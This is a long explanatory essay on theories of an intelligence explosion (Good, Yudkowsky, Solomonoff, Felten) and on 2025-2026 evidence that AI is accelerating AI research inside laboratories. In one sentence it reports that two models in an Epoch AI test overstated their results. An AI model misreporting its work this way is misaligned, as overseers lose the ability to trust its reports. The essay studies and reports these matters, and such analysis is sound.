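I. J. Good made this argument in a few lines of an article that most writers date to 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of such a machine. The passage that Vinge and many others have quoted from the article contains four steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
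2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The second and third steps are conceptual, because anyone who accepts the definition has to accept that the machine is a better designer than people are. The first and fourth steps need evidence. Good was too optimistic when he judged the first more likely than not to happen before 2000. He also wrote that an intelligence explosion, the fourth step, would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine could be a better designer than any person and still build a successor only slightly better than itself, which then builds one that is better by even less.

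In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the missing assumption. For the series to keep its pace, a machine that is smarter by some percentage must be able to build machines that are smarter by at least the same percentage. In his example of how this could fail, a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. The gains never stop, but together they come to only about 21 percent.

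Chalmers also noticed that the conclusion depends on how one measures intelligence. If intelligence doubles with each generation on one scale, it rises by equal steps on a logarithmic version of that scale, so the same growth can look explosive or steady. He therefore replaced general intelligence with a particular skill, such as programming, that helps a machine make successors with more of the same skill. In principle, a system could start such a series while still far below people in most other ways. Whether its successors' other abilities would improve along with programming is a separate empirical question.

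### Vinge's runaway and Kurzweil's merger

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway, but he thought it could begin in other ways. The first superhuman mind might emerge from a large computer network and its users, a close link between a person and a computer, or biological improvements to the brain. He argued for the runaway by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can imagine the results of an action without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would outpace people as people outpace animals. Vinge saw no reason why those minds would not also create more intelligent ones, at ever shorter intervals.

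The analogy supports one large jump better than an endless series of them, because people have long had an advantage over other animals without using it to redesign their own brains. Vinge also doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight.

Vinge expected progress in processors to slow in the early 2000s if nobody could automate design work. Progress in ordinary processors did slow then, but the cause was heat, so the slowdown is little evidence for or against his theory.

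Kurzweil's forecast differs from both. He expects people to merge with their machines, for example through nanobots that connect brains to the cloud, so he does not foresee a separate population of machines leaving humanity behind. His growth curve is also finite at every date. Good's explosion, in its strongest form, requires knowledge to grow at a rate proportional to its own size raised to a power above 1, and Sandberg quotes Kurzweil as doubting that anyone could justify such a model on theoretical grounds.

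### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky put the argument in its simplest arithmetic form in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Papworth (2005) reproduces the passage in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky starts with the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. He then restates it as a doubling for every two years of work, and finally for every two years of work as the researchers experience them. The three versions are equivalent while the researchers are human, but they differ once the researchers are computers, because a machine that thinks twice as fast does two years of work in one year.

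| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since machines took over | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours short of 4 years | 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 1 million times |

The times add up to four years, even though the doublings never end. If S is the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, then half of S is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which is S without its first term. So S/2 = S − 2, and S is 4. At the old pace, four years would have brought two doublings.

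This argument puts a sharp bend in the plot. The line runs straight until machines take over the research, then curves upward and turns vertical within four years. On a chart ten centimeters wide that covers a century, those four years take up four millimeters, so the curve would look like a corner. The date of the bend depends entirely on when machines take over. In an essay, Yudkowsky put the end of the series in 2021 by combining the speed of computers, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Chalmers, he later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing both the date and the argument from hardware trends.

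The arithmetic holds only if every part of the work speeds up along with the researchers. If six months of each two-year cycle go into building the chips, and faster thinking cannot shorten this, the doublings take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, approaching six months but never falling below it. Ten doublings then take eight years instead of twenty, but speed never becomes infinite. The fixed delay produces a break in trend rather than a runaway, and the plot settles into a new straight line four times as steep as the old one.

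Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's process a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. In his example of both together, each generation is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, and takes two years of its designers' subjective time to build. Speed and intelligence would then both pass every limit within four years of ordinary time, if physics allowed it.

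### Solomonoff's growing research community

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a fuller version eleven years before Yudkowsky. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let machines increase the number of researchers instead of their speed. In his equations, c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with a starting value of 1. The letter x stands for computing power per dollar, and R for the money spent each year on machine researchers:

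- dc/dt = R·x. Spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c. Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years. A community twice as large would do it in two. Together the equations give

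dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and because c is squared, it reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. By Solomonoff's calculation, infinity then arrives after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years. A smaller budget delays the explosion but does not prevent it.

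In 1985 he also guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand of them, about as many as there were computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would cut that to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity in about 2036.

The hardware forecast was good. Chips with the computing power of ten thousand brains cost about $57 million at the end of 2025 by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and about $570 million by Kurzweil's 2005 estimate. Solomonoff's $100 million is about $300 million in 2025 dollars. But he thought machines also had to acquire human problem-solving ability, and he allowed between one and fifty years for the general theory that he considered the main bottleneck.

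Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those last eleven years. He also pointed out that cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that belief in those not yet discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

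### The exponent

Sandberg's overview shows that many models of this kind come down to the equation that Moravec studied,

dW/dt = W^a,

where W is the level of technology or knowledge and a is a constant. Suppose W starts at 1. One case of each kind shows what the exponent does:

- If a is ½, the solution is W = (1 + t/2)². Growth continues forever but is slower than exponential, and W is 36 after ten units of time.
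- If a is 1, W = exp(t). Growth is exponential, and W is about 22,000 after ten units.
- If a is 2, W = 1/(1 − t). Growth is hyperbolic, and W becomes infinite after one unit.

As in Moravec's version, one unit of time is how long W would take to grow by a factor of e at its starting pace, which is 2.9 years for a technology that doubles every two years. Yudkowsky's series is the case where a is 2. If speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, it becomes infinite after 2.9 years rather than four.

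| Exponent a | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 2,000 | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 10 | 30 | Never |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart over the first tenfold gain, but only 1.1 leads to an explosion. The mathematics is beyond dispute, so people who disagree about runaway self-improvement mostly disagree about the value of the exponent a. Better machines raise it by doing more research, but it falls if each discovery makes the next one harder, as may happen.

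*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sorts opinions by how much a mind gains from reinvesting its improvements in itself. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so fast that a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. In a "combustion", a view Yudkowsky associates with Robin Hanson, machines gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and the economy eventually doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. In an "explosion", a single system improves its own programs, gets more hardware and improves again, all in less time than it takes to build a factory.

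Yudkowsky favored the intelligence explosion hypothesis, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to get exponentially harder to produce. He also argued that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to speed up their neurons, whereas a machine could do the equivalent. This answers the objection that people have not redesigned themselves. Yudkowsky himself called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and the evolutionary evidence is thin. Natural selection works differently from engineering, and only a lineage whose brains kept improving could have produced people able to study the question.

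### Felten and the chess ratings

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued for a low exponent in a 2018 series of blog posts that opened with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He first ruled out literally infinite growth, arguing that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human output had grown faster than exponentially for most of history. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 percent. Christiano agreed that such growth must end somewhere, but asked whether it would end before the economy was growing by 10 or 100 percent a year.

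Population stopped growing hyperbolically around 1970, when societies no longer had more children as they grew richer. Sandberg's overview suggests why machines could restart hyperbolic growth. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained machine, so the number of researchers would again rise with output.

Felten's main example was chess. From the 1980s on, the computing power behind chess programs and the efficiency of their methods both grew exponentially, yet the programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly. If designing machines resembles playing chess, exponentially more intelligence makes a machine only linearly better at designing its successor, so W grows at a rate proportional to log W.

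Such growth is barely faster than a straight line. Suppose W starts at 2.7, where its natural logarithm is 1, and at first rises by 1 a year. An exponential with the same start reaches 1,000 after 16 years and a million after 35. Felten's curve takes 176 years to reach 1,000 and about 79,000 years to reach a million. Kurzweil's growth rate, W·log W, is Felten's multiplied by W, which makes the growth double exponential.

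Felten admitted that nobody can be sure machine design is like chess, though he found it very plausible given what theorists know about how hard problems grow. One weakness of his example is the problem of scale that Chalmers described. A player 100 Elo points ahead can expect to win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A more serious weakness is that a program that plays better chess does not build better chess computers. The ratings measure how useful computing is for one task, whereas an explosion depends on how much new computing or better software a given amount of research produces. Felten's own history includes decades of exponential gains in both computing and software, which is less discouraging for the explosion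 argument than his straight line.

### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

Computers have helped to design computers for decades without setting off runaway improvement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explained this with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. The friend has used money to make money, but his total earnings still grow linearly, only slightly faster. They would grow exponentially if he kept using the interest to buy more bonds.

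Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of a loop by pushing on one part of it and seeing how much the rest speeds up. He imagined restricting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998, then ten years old, or giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that a doubling would take 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18. The engineers used computers in their work, but the speed of those computers did not hold them back.

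A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would connect many old machines and hardly notice the cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be harder. Neither had worked at Intel or had measurements, so the figures are guesses. If they are even roughly right, they undermine Kurzweil's model, in which knowledge grows in direct proportion to computing power. By that rule, engineers with computers a hundred times as fast would have made discoveries a hundred times as fast.

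The result changes if the engineers are programs that run on the chips they design. Let y be the working time they have experienced. Computing speed is e^y, and they experience time at the speed of their computers, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at the date C. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings in the future would speed up progress 64-fold. If chip technology stalled for ten years of their time while they ran at 64 times human speed, the outside world would wait eight weeks.

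The example assumes that factories and tools speed up along with the engineers. Yudkowsky did not expect this scenario to happen, because cheaper computing would also let people run more researchers, and someone would try to make them smarter as well as faster. But the example shows why the historical record cannot settle the dispute. Progress could depend on calendar time or on researchers' working time, and the same straight line fits both theories, because the two kinds of time have passed at the same rate while researchers have been human.

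### When ideas get harder to find

Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but Bloom and colleagues found diminishing returns in chip research. In their equation, (dW/dt)/W = c·N/W^β, N is research effort, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

People often cite this result against an intelligence explosion, but for chips it points the other way. If machines do the research and the budget is fixed, the number of researchers that money can buy rises in proportion to W. Replacing N with W gives

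dW/dt = c·W^(2 − β),

so the exponent a is 2 − β, and growth explodes whenever β is below 1. At their estimate of 0.2 for chips, a is 1.8. For the American economy as a whole, where β is above 3, the exponent is below −1, and each gain takes longer than the one before. Diminishing returns therefore rule out a runaway in some fields and not in others, and a forecaster has to measure them in the field that machines would take over.

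Attention has since shifted from chips to software, because a better program can be used immediately, while a better chip must first be manufactured. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025), two researchers at the research organization Forethought, concluded from the rate at which research had improved algorithms that the feedback from AI improving its own software could overcome diminishing returns.

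Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculate that if machines reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They summarize diminishing returns with r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If doubling the number of researchers doubles their useful output, these values correspond to an exponent a between about 1.17 and 1.47.

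Chan and colleagues infer that, without other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The time depends heavily on the starting point and on r. If algorithms improve threefold a year when machines take over, the growth law gives 1.7 years for an r of 1.9 and nearly five years for an r of 1.2. If they improve tenfold a year, it gives ten months and 2.3 years for the same values of r. All four estimates would be longer if researchers duplicated one another's work. The data used to estimate r are limited and come from a period when people did the research.

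### Can researchers replace computing?

Even a million brilliant AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. How much they could achieve with a fixed supply of chips depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, or σ, which measures how easily a laboratory can make up for scarce computing with more research labor. If σ is zero, more labor cannot make up for a shortage of computing at all.

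The table below shows how much research a laboratory does when its workforce grows and its computing stays the same. The figures come from the standard formula, with labor and computing weighted equally and the starting level set to 1.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, computing limits how much research can grow. In the first column, research at most doubles, so machine researchers would give progress only a one-time boost. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that better software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as knowledge grew. They consider this implausible, because the same condition would let a constant number of human researchers cause an explosion. When σ is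 above 1, the outcome depends on diminishing returns, as before.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If the laboratories responded by buying far more computing per employee, then computing and employees can probably substitute for each other. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which is high enough for an explosion.

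They then measured computing instead by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

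The data are too weak to decide between the two results. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

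The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Chan and colleagues think software alone could not improve at a runaway pace if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they do not know whether they must. Researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, and better researchers might learn more from them. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so small tests would have understated the value of one of the field's most important inventions.

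Eth and Davidson suggest a way around the limit, since better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same algorithms improve the largest models by an equal factor, so the number of experiments a laboratory can run at the frontier does not change. More chips would help, but new factories take years to build, and in 2026 the memory shortage made computing more expensive for many buyers.

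### Tasks that people keep and time that nobody can skip

Computing is only one of the things that could slow machines' self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labor, training data, and the computing that runs the machine researchers. Human labor remains a limit as long as only people can do some of the tasks. If those tasks make up a tenth of the work and nothing can proceed without them, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if machines finish the rest instantly.

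The outcome then depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating efficiency, which lets the same computers do more of the work machines can already do, from capability, which moves tasks from people to machines. If each doubling of technology halves the human share, the ceiling on research speed doubles too and may never stop progress. If the share stops shrinking at a tenth, the ceiling stays at a tenfold speedup. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need.

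Chan and colleagues know of no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They expect large differences in training data between fields. A machine can check a proof or time a program within seconds and learn from the result, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results.

Delays slow a runaway process but do not necessarily prevent it. Yudkowsky's example is the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from decaying fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In any feedback loop, the speed of growth depends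 on both the gain per cycle and the length of the cycle, though Yudkowsky did not mean that minds behave like uranium.

In AI the longest cycle is the training run, which can take three months or more. If every generation of machines needed a new run, there could be at most four generations a year. The effective compute behind leading models already doubles about four times a year, so each generation would have to more than double it to beat the present pace. Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

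These delays also affect where a bend would first appear. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. An explosion in software alone would make the best AI systems improve faster and faster without changing the trend in Kurzweil's plot of computing per dollar. His line would steepen only after machines had designed better chips and manufacturers had learned to make them.

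## Signs that machines are speeding up their own development

Evidence about AI building AI bears on three questions: how much of the work AI does, whether that has made progress faster, and whether faster progress makes the next speed-up larger. The questions are separate because a laboratory could hand most of its work to machines without progressing any faster, and it could speed up once without setting off runaway acceleration.

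A company's internal records can show how much of its AI development work is done by AI. If AI has sped up progress, some measure of ability should rise more steeply from about the time the AI became useful, and neither extra chips nor extra staff should explain the change. If the speed-up feeds itself, the slope should keep increasing as developers start using each new model. A slope that increased once and then stayed constant would point to a one-time gain.

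### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Before the company released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's software. By May 2026 the share was above 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported that the share passed 90 percent in September.

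The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says growth sped up in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and again in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. It also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to the later filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. That is more than a fivefold increase in one quarter, and nobody has suggested that the company's research sped up that much, so lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

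In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

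The jump from 1 to 26 percent may exaggerate how quickly Claude's abilities changed. If many tasks were already close to the line between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement would move many of them across it. The grading is also uncertain. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

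### Agents that do research on their own

Some tests give a whole research problem to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In a test Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude worked on a problem in AI safety by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and their work cost roughly $18,000.

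Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

In both tests the agents could measure their progress and try again. Agents did much worse when they had to come up with a good idea first. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve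 the task, and they already knew of the human method.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The study covered only two questions and one training method, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the failures fit Anthropic's view that the main remaining gap is "research taste", the judgment of which problems are worth solving.

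### From more code to faster progress

Outside the laboratories, most of the extra code has not turned into extra products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as summarized by MIT Sloan, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Code review may be one bottleneck. In March 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

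AI researchers themselves report much larger gains. The Decoder reported that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By autumn, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

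In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of this kind provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Thomas Kwa of METR used the code figures instead. He argued that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. Progress still might not double, because a faster researcher may have to wait for chips to run experiments.

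### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR also produces the best-known chart of AI's abilities. Its researchers time human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI agents. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic axis. The task lengths below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the doubling times are calculated from those lengths and the models' release dates.

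| Model | Released | Task length | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 1.2 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR originally found a doubling about every seven months. For models released since 2024 the figure is about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The doubling time has halved, but there is little evidence that it is still shrinking. The apparent further acceleration in the last row of the table is uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be eight months at the low end and six weeks at the high end. Opus 4.6 solved so many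 of the hardest tasks that METR could not tell where its limit was. Claude Mythos later reached sixteen hours and came close to exhausting the test.

Epoch AI compared curve shapes on four measures of ability and found an acceleration in three. Two straight trends fit those three best, a steeper one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, followed a single straight line. The acceleration came with reasoning models in 2024, when agents could do little useful research, so it is hard to attribute to self-improvement.

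Critics mainly object to what the chart covers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar and that the tasks are confined to software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart with new data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Self-improvement depends on such research, so the slower growth matters more here than the benchmark does.

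### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from an investigation of one company. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. They published their conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

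METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models stronger than anything the public had used. After weighing other evidence, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

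METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The timing fits, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it lasted. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, although METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more.

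Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

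The published test scores can be interpreted in other ways. Toby Ord noted that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. If scores rise 15 points a year and one model adds a jump of 7 points, that year's gain is 22, even though the underlying pace has not changed. After allowing for such a jump, Ord still found an acceleration, but a smaller one, with progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos and also found a smaller acceleration, with a slope 1.63 times as steep.

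Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, disputes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, whereas Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a separate acceleration, one might expect the leading models to have sped up twice and now to be improving four times as fast as they originally did, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same change in training. METR allows for part of this explanation. In a list of caveats that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, it warns that Anthropic's growth before the break may have been unusually slow.

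Rodriguez reports two replies to the skeptics. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and METR says the rest made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it. An acceleration of between 1.4-fold and twofold therefore seems likely. Well-placed investigators judge that AI caused most of it, but the public evidence neither establishes this nor rules it out.

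Anthropic set itself a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, and said in its August risk report that it was still below this level. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning line. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

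### The bend in pretraining loss

The sharpest bend in any public series is in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next, the loss over n tokens is

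log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would score 0.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for its models from GPT-3.5 onward, using a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that began to solve important open problems in mathematics in 2026 scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right token.

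Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a broken line for METR to the pretraining losses of 13 of the models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With ordinary scaling, the decline would be expected to slow, because each further increase in computing and text removes less of the remaining error.

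The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier line was nearly flat. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Meanwhile, OpenAI was improving its models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever produced a good result. Pretraining loss does not measure this stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's ability index, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports from Kaplan's post.

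| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Ability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but was not the most capable. Loss falling seven times faster is therefore very different from AI improving seven times faster.

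The bend also has a mundane explanation, which *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) treats as the default. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods developed in the meantime, and then used the much larger stock of chips it had built up. gw criticized METR for leaving this possibility out of its analysis.

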